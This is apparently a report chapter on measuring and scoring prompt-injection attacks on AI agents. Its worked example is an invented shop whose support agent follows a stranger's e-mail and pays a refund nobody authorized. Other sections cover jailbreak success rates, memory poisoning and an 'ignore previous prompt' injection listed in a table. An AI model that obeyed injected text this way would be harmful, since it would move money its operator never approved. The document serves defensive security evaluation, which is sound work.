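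Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, describe fixed rules as inflexible and poor at detecting implicit risks. They describe language-model judges as better at reading meaning but inconsistent and sometimes biased. The right answer is not always clear, so they built separate strict and lenient versions of their test data for ambiguous cases. Shahriar and colleagues also cite a criticism that one agent benchmark's judge could itself fall for the injections it was scoring.

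Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how errors by the judge distort a rate. Let α be the true success probability. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes. Then, on average:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge is right in 80% of cases for each system. On the first system, the judge makes more false negatives than false positives, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 46%. On the second, it makes more false positives than false negatives, so the measured ASR is 60%. The second system looks worse only because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes.

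When attacks rarely succeed, false alarms distort the measured ASR more than missed successes do. Suppose the shop had used a judge that detects 90% of real refunds but also flags 3% of failed attacks as successes. A measured ASR of 6% would then correspond to a true rate of (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or about 3.4%, and nearly half of the apparent successes would be false alarms.

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Checking the judge once, on one system, is therefore not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy for each target and each attack method, and Dehghantanha suggests that people review 10–20% of the results, sampled from every type of attack.

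### How precise is 6%?

Another 200 runs might well have produced nine successes or 15, so the ASR needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a proportion because it still works when successes are rare. If p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.06 and n = 200, this gives 3.5% to 10.2%.

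That range is too narrow for the shop's data because the formula assumes 200 independent runs, but the five runs of each e-mail have the same wording. If the first run of an e-mail succeeds, the second is much more likely to succeed than a run of a different e-mail. Suppose each of the four effective e-mails succeeded in three of its five runs and the other 36 e-mails never succeeded. Most of the uncertainty then comes from having tested only 40 e-mails.

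The testers can correct for this by treating each text as one observation. They take the standard deviation of the 40 success rates and divide it by √40, which gives a standard error (the typical error of the estimate) of 2.9 percentage points. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n), which assumes independent runs, gives only 1.7. The squared standard error is about 2.9 times as large as that formula implies, so the 200 runs carry roughly as much information as 68 independent ones. With n = 68, the Wilson interval becomes about 2.4% to 14.3%.

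Running each text 50 times would produce 2,000 runs but hardly narrow this interval. Adding new texts would narrow it far more. Dehghantanha recommends computing intervals by bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws random samples from the results and measures how much the rate varies. Here the program should draw texts and keep all five runs of each, because drawing single runs would again treat the runs as independent, which they are not.

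The 46% figure depends on the same assumption. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and 1 − 0.94¹⁰ is about 46%. Whether this describes a real attacker depends on what the attacker does:

| The attacker's ten tries | Chance of at least one refund |
|---|---|
| A text chosen at random from the 40 each time | 46% |
| One text chosen at random, sent ten times | About 10% |
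| One of the four effective texts, sent ten times | Over 99% |

The last two rows assume that effective texts work 60% of the time and the others never work. Even the 46% is imprecise, because if the true rate per run could be anywhere from 2.4% to 14.3%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries could be from about 21% to 79%.

An interval also covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts. If those had been independent draws, the upper Wilson limit on the success rate would be about 0.06%. Willison still advised against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. He is right that failed attempts, however many, don't show that an untried kind of attack would fail.

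### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) do not support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and what truly counts as success. Comparing two ASRs can show that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, if the ASRs meet two conditions.

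The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical analogy. If doctors compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a larger trial would not make the comparison valid.

Huang and colleagues made a similar mistake in a well-known jailbreak study. They reported that their method had a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, a rival method that adds an optimized string of characters to a request. For GCG, they generated one response per request. For their own method, they generated eight responses at each of 49 sampling settings, selected the most promising of the 392, and counted a success if it was harmful. If each try has only a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%.

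Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the advantage came from repetition. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (the temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature because more requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. At a 5% chance per try, 49 tries give about a 92% chance of at least one success.

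In one experiment, plain requests with no jailbreak were each sent to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

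The second condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its underlying probability. An ASR can fail this condition because the judge makes errors or because the test requests are poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests in the earlier study's "political activities" category. They judged that complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high ASR on such requests is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

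These experiments used chatbots and old models, so their percentages don't transfer to today's agents. The argument does apply to them, because it depends on how people calculate the rates. A shop can still compare its agent before and after a repair if it uses the same attack texts, number of runs and success rule, and checks that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. Comparing its 6% with a figure from another company's report is much harder to justify. If the shop only wants to know whether an attack is possible, one verified refund to a stranger is enough.

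### Where the count is taken, and at what cost

An attack on an agent passes through several stages, and researchers may count success at any of them. Shahriar and colleagues give the example of WASP, a benchmark for web agents, where up to 85.7% of attacks diverted the agent from its task but only 16.7% achieved the attacker's final goal. For another attack, which plants false entries in an agent's memory, the success rate was 81.2% when researchers counted retrieval of a planted entry and 62.6% when they counted the final effect.

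In the invented example, the agent might call the refund tool in 30 runs, and the payment service might block 18 of those calls. The ASR would be 15% at the tool call and 6% at the payment. The higher figure shows how often the model obeys the attacker, and the gap shows how much the payment service prevents. Reporting the 15% alone would exaggerate the present loss, but leaving it out would hide how much depends on a single check.

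Few papers give enough detail for readers to make this distinction. Of the 86 papers on threats to agents that Shahriar and colleagues analysed, 66 had ASR or a similar score as their main result. Only 19 of those also reported utility (how well the agent does its ordinary work) under the same attack. Utility matters because an agent that refuses every e-mail can have a low ASR but can't help customers. Only 14 papers reported how many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) or how much time the attack took.

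Shahriar and colleagues also found two studies that both reported an average ASR of 84.30%, but one averaged over 13 models and the other over three application areas, and they counted different events. Shahriar and colleagues recommend that researchers state the denominator and the success condition, and report utility, cost and the final success rate alongside any intermediate rate. For the shop, this would mean reporting 12 payments in 200 runs, along with the share of genuine refund requests that the agent still handled correctly.

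### Rates by number of attempts

CAISI's 2025 tests showed early on that trying each attack only once can be misleading. CAISI took five hostile tasks, ranging from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and ran each attack 25 times. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt, and 80% when an attack counted as successful if any of its 25 attempts worked. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been almost 100%. Attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so an attack that has failed 20 times will probably fail again.

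System cards, in which developers describe a model's capabilities and safety tests, now sometimes give such figures. The last column of this table shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

| Test | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% in 25 | Nearly 100% |
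| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the last two rows from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. In every row, the single-attempt rate greatly understates the risk from a persistent attacker, while the formula for independent tries overstates it. Evaluators therefore need to make 100 attempts to measure the 100-attempt rate reliably.

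In July 2026, Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts on the indirect-injection benchmark, at 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table's rows for Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 come from tests with different attacks, so they don't show that Opus 5 is more than 20 times as robust as Opus 4.5.

Results also vary with what the agent is doing. The same card reports a rate for Opus 4.6 of 78.6% in a graphical interface and 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the 78.6% fell to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper Wilson limit is 2.9%, so the result is consistent with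 a low but nonzero rate.

Developers have not adopted a common format for reporting attack success rates. VentureBeat compared documents from the first half of 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported rates by number of attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.6 distinguished between attack routes. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed directly into the chat.

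Competitions expose models to more varied attacks than a fixed test set does. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but seldom the other way around. A tester with limited time might therefore start with attacks that have already beaten a strong model.

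The number of attempts the shop should report on depends on how many an attacker can make. Anyone can send its support address a thousand e-mails, so a single-attempt success rate greatly understates the risk unless the shop limits or detects repeated tries. The model provider's figures can't replace the shop's own test, because they describe the model in the provider's scenarios, and the shop's risk also depends on its prompt, its refund tool and the checks between them.

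## Severity scores from ordinary software applied to agents

The stranger's e-mail works 6% of the time, but an e-mail that only makes the agent rude could work just as often. To decide what to repair first, the shop also needs to know how much harm each issue allows. Security teams usually rate the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US-based non-profit, manages CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023.

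### Scoring the stranger's e-mail

An assessor fills in eleven base metrics. Five describe how hard the attack is, and six describe the harm. Three of the harm metrics cover the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and the other three cover subsequent systems, which are anything else the attack damages. The table gives one reasonable set of answers for the e-mail that makes the shop's agent pay a refund to a stranger.

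| Metric | Possible values | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Network | The e-mail arrives over the internet |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, high | Low | The attacker has no filter to get around |
| Attack requirements (AT) | None, present | None | The attack needs no unusual set-up |
| Privileges required (PR) | None, low, high | None | Anyone can write to the support address |
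| User interaction (UI) | None, passive, active | None | No employee has to open the e-mail |
| Confidentiality of the vulnerable system (VC) | None, low, high | None | The agent reveals no data |
| Integrity of the vulnerable system (VI) | None, low, high | High | The agent makes payments that the shop never authorized |
| Availability of the vulnerable system (VA) | None, low, high | None | The agent keeps running |
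| The same three for subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | None, low, high | None | The assessor counts the refund tool as part of the agent |

Assessors write these answers as a line of abbreviations called a vector:

CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N

A program then calculates the score from the answers. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that in version 3.1, each answer had a numerical weight that went into a formula. Version 4.0 uses a lookup table instead. The program first sorts the answers into six groups, called equivalence sets, and gives each group a digit, with 0 for the most severe. An open-source calculator that Debian distributes joins the six digits into a code called the MacroVector.

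| Digit | What it depends on | The stranger's e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack vector, privileges and user interaction | 0 |
| 2 | Attack complexity and attack requirements | 0 |
| 3 | Harm to the vulnerable system | 1 |
| 4 | Harm to subsequent systems | 2 |
| 5 | Whether attackers already exploit the flaw | 0 |
| 6 | Whether the harm hits something the operator especially needs | 0 |

The last two digits depend on optional metrics. According to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, a machine-readable version of the system from a US security centre, the sixth digit is 0 if, for example, the harm to integrity and the operator's need for integrity are both high. The shop has left the optional metrics blank, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, assigns each blank metric its most severe value.

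The e-mail's MacroVector is 001200. The lookup table gives 8.8 for the worst vulnerability with that code. The e-mail damages only integrity, and a worse flaw with the same code would damage more, so the calculator subtracts a little and returns 8.7.

A score of 0 means no severity, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical. NIST lists these bands for CVSS version 3.0, and version 4.0 keeps them. The score for the stranger's e-mail therefore falls in the High band.

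### Where assessors can disagree

Anyone who enters this vector gets 8.7, but two competent assessors might choose different vectors, partly because of the 6% success rate. CVSS rates attack complexity as low only if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and most of the testers' e-mails never worked. One assessor could treat the model's tendency to refuse as a built-in defence that the attacker must bypass, which would make attack complexity high. Another could note that the attacker may need several tries, which version 4.0 covers under attack requirements. Either change, or both together, lowers the score to 8.2.

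There is also a good argument for leaving the complexity low. CVSS assessors are supposed to assume an attacker who knows the target well, and such an attacker would send one of the four effective e-mails, which worked in 60% of their runs. In any case, each of these metrics has only two values, so a flaw that works 6% of the time can get the same score as one that works 60%. The shop should report the success rate next to the score.

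User interaction is easier to score. This CVSS metric records whether a person other than the attacker has to take part. The shop's agent reads its own mail, so the value is "none". Replacing the employee who used to open the mail made the attack easier, so it should not lower the score. An assessor who treated the agent as that employee and counted opening a message as passive interaction would lower the score to 7.1. "Passive" is the right value if an assistant reads mail only when an employee asks for a summary.

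The hardest choice is which system to call vulnerable. CVSS version 3.1 had a metric called Scope for flaws whose effects cross from one system's authority into another's. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* removes Scope and adds separate impact metrics for subsequent systems, but the assessor still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. If the whole agent is the vulnerable system, the false refund damages the agent's own integrity. If only the orchestrator is vulnerable, most of the damage falls on the refund tool, which becomes a subsequent system.

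The version 4.0 calculation gives these scores for the same e-mail:

| Assessor's reading | Change to the vector | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | None | 8.7 | High |
| Success is unreliable | AT:P or AC:H | 8.2 | High |
| The agent stands in for a reader | UI:P | 7.1 | High |
| Both of these | AT:P, UI:P | 6.0 | Medium |
| Refunds are small, so the harm is limited | VI:L | 6.9 | Medium |
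| Only the orchestrator is vulnerable | VI:L, SI:H | 7.7 | High |
| The agent is vulnerable, and the payment company's records also suffer | SI:H | 9.2 | Critical |

The same e-mail can therefore be rated Medium, High or Critical. The shop can avoid most of this variation by using the same boundary for every issue. Since it already counts issues for the agent as a whole, it makes sense to treat the whole agent as the vulnerable system too.

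### Do the scores tell attacks on language models apart?

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) was an early test of these scores on attacks against language models. The researchers collected 56 published attacks, eight for each of seven types, and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI each score every attack under CVSS version 3 and three other systems. They then averaged the scores and checked the models' reasoning.

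Many of the CVSS metrics hardly varied. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most attacks needed no privileges. Evasion attacks, which fool a model with small changes to a text, scored either 5.9 or 7.5. Attacks that extract training data and attacks that test whether a text was in the training data scored either 6.8 or 8.6. Within each of these three types, the scores differed only because of attack complexity. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for such attacks, and suggest adding success rates and harms such as misinformation.

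The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. If nearly all attacks on language models arrive over a network, "network" is the correct answer, even if it does little to help rank them. The scores for the eight prompt injections also varied, from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical).

The scoring is also questionable. The researchers tested the method on nine older vulnerabilities, and it matched the official CVSS vector for seven of them, but those vectors were public and the models may have memorized them. Three of the published scores for black-box jailbreaks don't match their vectors. Two are 7.2 but should be 5.8, and one is 5.4 but should be 3.7, so all three are one severity band too high. One model also marked user interaction as required because the attacker had to interact with the chatbot, until a researcher explained that the metric concerns people other than the attacker.

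A larger framework tried to get around the problem by scoring whole attack paths. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, modelled a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can consult health records. They drew trees of the steps an attacker would take towards a goal, such as corrupting medical advice, and matched each step to a similar vulnerability with a public CVSS score. From that vulnerability they took the four version 3.1 metrics that describe ease of attack, and multiplied their weights:

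Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

For prompt injection, the attacker first needs a way to put text in front of the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi considered five ways, with exploitability scores from 2.07 (a stolen access key) to 3.89 (malware on a user's computer). The attacker would choose the easiest, so this stage gets 3.89. The injection itself also gets 3.89, and so does the whole path, because a path is as hard as its hardest stage. Adding 3.60 for serious harm to integrity and rounding up gives a final score of 7.5.

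Many other paths also scored near 7.5, including errors in the orchestrator, which need quite different repairs. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their own modelling choices. They concentrated on network attacks that need little skill and no account, and gave each goal exactly one kind of serious harm. They also found that CVSS 3.1 has no metric for an agent caught in an endless loop of tool calls or for prompts that run up a huge bill. They had to approximate these with the ordinary metrics, so different families of attack got similar values and the ranking distinguished less clearly between them. They expect version 4.0 to fit better but have not yet tested it.

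The framework was more useful for comparing repairs. Protections around the prompt reduced the path's exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22, which would lower the final score from 7.5 to 5.9. Securing all five ways of reaching the model reduced exploitability to 1.62, for a final score of 5.3. Adding human approval as well did not lower the score further, because the calculation uses only the hardest stage. In practice an attacker has to succeed at every stage, so an approval step may well stop attacks without changing the score.

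### OWASP's risk rating

The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology is a general method for rating software risks and predates OWASP's lists for language models. The assessor rates likelihood and impact separately by scoring a set of factors from 0 to 9. Likelihood covers the attackers (their skill, motive, opportunity and number) and the flaw (how easy it is to find and exploit, how well known it is, and whether the operator would notice an attack). Impact covers technical harm, lost money, damage to reputation, non-compliance and privacy violations.

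The assessor averages the likelihood factors and the impact factors separately. An average below 3 is Low, from 3 to just under 6 is Medium, and 6 or more is High. A grid then combines the two ratings. High likelihood with medium impact gives High overall, and high likelihood with high impact gives Critical. One prompt injection in the 2024 study told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Its likelihood factors averaged 6.5 (High) and its impact factors about 5.1 (Medium), so the overall rating was High.

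That study is also a test of whether the two methods agree, because it applied both to the same attacks. These are the published bands for its eight prompt injections:

| Prompt injection | CVSS | OWASP risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore previous prompt | High | High |
| Indirect instruction injection | Medium | High |
| Formalized prompt injection | High | High |
| Injection through file input | Medium | Critical |
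| Universal prompt injection | Critical | High |
| Virtual prompt injection | Medium | Critical |
| Chat history tampering | Medium | Medium |
| Attack on a model used as judge | Medium | Medium |

The bands differ for four of the eight attacks, and by two steps for two of them. Part of the difference may be noise, because the models' answers were inconsistent. Perplexity AI, for example, rated the harm to confidentiality from the same white-box jailbreaks differently under the two methods. The methods also measure different things, because OWASP's rating includes the attacker's motive and the harm to the business, and so estimates risk, while a CVSS base score leaves both out. "High" therefore doesn't mean the same under both methods, and a report should use one method throughout or label each band with its method.

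OWASP's method also requires more guesswork. The shop can check whether a stranger needs an account, but it can only guess how many strangers are motivated to try. The answers also depend on the system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, assigns each threat a severity level and states which kinds of system it concerns. A poisoned document is a serious threat to an agent that retrieves documents but is irrelevant to a chatbot that doesn't.

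### Letting a language model assign the score

Scoring by hand is slow, so companies increasingly consider giving the task to language models. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested how well this works in *Narratives Mislead*. They collected 4,281 public reports from bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outside researchers for finding flaws. For 240 of these, the company and the researcher had agreed on a full CVSS version 3 vector. They then had eight models score those 240 under several kinds of prompt.

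The best combination of model and prompt gave the correct severity band for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "Medium". A small model trained on other reports reached 56.3%, but Feng and colleagues call this an optimistic upper bound because they chose the training settings using the same 240 reports.

The errors were mostly overestimates. Every combination scored at least 45.4% of the reports too high, and the worst scored 91.0% of them too high. Even the most accurate combination was off by 1.58 points on average. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 reports whose true rating was Low. Random errors would largely cancel out over many reports, but these errors make minor flaws look as urgent as serious ones and move them up the repair list.

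To find the cause, Feng and colleagues studied four reports in depth and read the models' reasoning. They found three mistakes:

- The models treated possible harm as harm that had happened. One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the report mentioned that someone could use this to plant a login key. The agreed vector had no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw disclosed nothing, yet every model that gave a usable rating called the loss high.
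- They confused the size of the damage with its reach into other systems. All eight got an example from the CVSS specification itself wrong, in which a flaw in Microsoft Word endangers the computer's system files. The correct answer is that the scope does not change.
- They filled gaps with the worst case. If a report didn't say whether an attacker could reach the flaw over a network, the models tended to assume so.

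Four reports are limited evidence for what caused the errors on 240, though the upward drift in scores across the whole set fits the explanation. Most of the models were also old by October 2026. In a small test, the study gave a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, a report about a website that let users change their e-mail address without a password. From the original text, the model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored the vulnerability 6.1. The score fell to 4.2 when the researchers separated observed effects from claimed consequences.

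The same mistake is easy to make with reports about agents. A tester who gets one refund out of the shop's agent may add that an attacker "could" take all the shop's money or read every customer's address. But an assessor can also underrate a vulnerability by scoring only what the tester did. In another of the four reports, a weaker model scored only the harmless file that the researcher had created and underrated the power to overwrite files. The shop's score should reflect the attacker's ability to order refunds, regardless of the amount the tester took.

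Feng and colleagues recommend that a model produce only the vector and that an ordinary program calculate the score. Two models had given 9.8 for a vector whose correct score is 10.0. Feng and colleagues also suggest that a person check any High or Critical rating that depends on a chain of consequences or on missing information.

These results make the 2024 study's scores harder to trust, since GPT-4o was used in both studies and language models tend to overrate severity. But the human ratings are not a perfect standard either. The US National Vulnerability Database and the bug-bounty platform scored three of the four reports differently. For the missing password check, the database listed 3.5 (Low) and the platform listed 8.1 (High).

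### The case for CVSS

Despite these problems, the shop has good reasons to use CVSS. Its scanners, its suppliers and the public databases already use it. The vector shows why the refund flaw has a score of 8.7, so a reader can dispute a particular answer, which is impossible with a bare "High". Most of the shop's other issues, such as the SQL injection and the missing ownership check, are ordinary software flaws, which CVSS was designed to score. Even scores designed for agents, such as OWASP's AIVSS, start from a CVSS score.

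FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk", so some of the criticism also faults CVSS for not doing what it was never meant to do. Optional metrics adjust the score for a particular operator's situation. If the shop knows of no real attack and no public instructions for one, it can record that, and the score falls from 8.7 to 6.6. For a test copy of the agent that cannot pay anyone, an assessor can set the impact to none, which makes the score 0. In version 4.0, a score that uses only the base metrics is called CVSS-B. CVSS-BT adds threat information, CVSS-BE adds the operator's environment, and CVSS-BTE includes all three.

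Version 4.0's separate metrics for subsequent systems partly address another complaint, which is that an agent often does its damage elsewhere, for instance in a bank account or a customer's inbox. The studies of language-model attacks described here all used version 3, so there is little evidence yet on whether the newer version distinguishes between such attacks better. Version 4.0 still has no metric for how often an attack works or how much freedom the agent has.

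CVSS is reproducible only in the step from vector to score. People choose the vector, and different assessors' choices can produce scores several points apart. A report should therefore print the full vector beside every score, with a sentence explaining any choice that another assessor might dispute.

### EPSS and the chance of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST manages along with CVSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. A statistical model updates the estimates daily using data on vulnerabilities and past attacks. Readers sometimes confuse EPSS with CVSS, but a flaw can have a CVSS score of 9.8 and a very low EPSS probability because attackers have little interest in the product.

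EPSS also differs from the attack success rate, though both are percentages. An EPSS value of 6% would mean that exploitation is unlikely in the coming month, whereas the shop's 6% success rate applies once somebody is attacking.

EPSS covers few agent flaws because it scores only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier, and flaws in an organization's own code or in a hosted model seldom get one. Its estimates may also be unreliable for agent flaws that do have an identifier, because security sensors often recognize attacks by fixed patterns in network traffic. A hostile e-mail in ordinary English has no fixed pattern, so successful attacks may never enter the data EPSS uses.

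EPSS can still help with the open-source libraries inside the orchestrator and the memory, because their published flaws have identifiers. The shop has to judge for itself how likely the injection issue is to be exploited, based on how easily a stranger can reach the inbox and how much money a refund can bring.

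## Severity scores that add the agent's capabilities

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) takes a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to features of the agent, such as how much it remembers and whether anyone can trace its decisions. The CVSS score of 8.7 for the stranger's e-mail does not depend on these features of the shop's agent. OWASP's example is an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an autonomous agent could read the database, interpret the results and e-mail them to a competitor.

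The project's leader announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). OWASP expected to publish version 1.0 in 2026 (*OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*, 2025), but version 0.8 appears to be the latest as of October.

### The ten factors

An assessor scores ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (fully present). This table condenses OWASP's criteria and adds plausible values for the invented shop's agent.

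| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured input only | Plain language for questions and look-ups | Plain language drives tools and plans | 1 |
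| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between roles | Takes on roles freely | 0 |
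| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompt or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |

The shop's values add up to 5.5, which OWASP calls the factor sum. Another assessor might score the tools 1 because the refund tool can send money to any card. They might also score multi-agent 0.5 if they count the tracking server as a service the agent coordinates with. Each factor has the same weight, so long-term memory counts as much as the ability to act without approval.

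### The formula

The assessor first calculates an uplift, then the final score:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

OWASP requires a base score from CVSS version 4.0. The first bracket is the room left between that score and 10, and the factor sum determines how much of the room the uplift fills. The other two inputs have three possible values each:

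| Input | Situation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | Attackers are exploiting the flaw | 1.00 |
| | A working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists (default) | 0.97 |
| | No known exploit | 0.50 |
| Mitigation factor | Defences are absent or ineffective (default) | 1.00 |
| | Defences are incomplete, unreliable or untested | 0.83 |
| | Defences are effective, tested and consistently enforced | 0.67 |

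OWASP sets the default threat multiplier close to 1 because a prompt injection is ordinary language that attackers can copy and send, and because they can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. The default mitigation factor does not reduce the score for defences, since those for agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. An assessor who wants a lower factor has to show that the defences work.

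In OWASP's worked example of cascading failures, one of ten, an attacker sends a message to a customer-facing agent, which passes it on to other agents. The message crashes them and corrupts their data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1 and a factor sum of 8.

1. The room above the CVSS score is 10 − 7.1 = 2.9.
2. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.2504.
3. With no credit for defences, the score is (7.1 + 2.2504) × 1 = 9.3504.
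4. Rounded to one decimal place, it is 9.4.

The flaw moves from High to Critical. For the stranger's e-mail, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 0.7, so its score also becomes 9.4.

### How the formula compresses scores

The formula is easier to understand after some rearranging. Let a be the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. Before mitigation:

AIVSS = 10a + (1 − a) × CVSS

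Every flaw therefore starts with 10a points, and each CVSS point adds 1 − a. For the shop, a is 0.5335, so a flaw starts with about 5.3 points and each CVSS point adds about 0.47.

| CVSS score | AIVSS, factor sum 5.5 (the shop) | AIVSS, factor sum 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 2.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 5.0 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In an agent with a factor sum of 9, the least severe flaw that CVSS can register scores 8.7, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or higher is rated Critical. A factor sum that high is realistic, because OWASP uses 9 in its example of tool misuse and 9.5 in its example of an attack on an orchestrator.

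The formula gives even a harmless flaw a positive score. In the shop's test copy, which cannot pay anyone, the flaw has a CVSS score of 0. Even if an assessor lowers the factor sum to 4.5 because the copy has less autonomy and no working refund tool, the result is 4.4 (Medium). OWASP's reporting format allows a CVSS score of 0, so assessors have to exclude such flaws themselves.

If all issues in one agent share a factor sum and the same two multipliers, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS and only reduces the differences between their scores, so the shop would learn nothing new about which flaw to repair first. AIVSS is more useful for comparing flaws in different agents. A flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 9 scores 9.4, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 2 scores 8.4. A company with both agents has some reason to look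 at the first flaw sooner.

OWASP isn't clear on whether the flaws in one agent should all get the same factor sum. It describes the factors as capabilities of the system, but in its examples it counts only the capabilities that matter to the flaw being scored. For an agent with a malicious software library, it scores the language factor as 0 because the attack works through code. Scoring each flaw separately could change how an agent's flaws rank against each other, but it requires ten more judgments per flaw.

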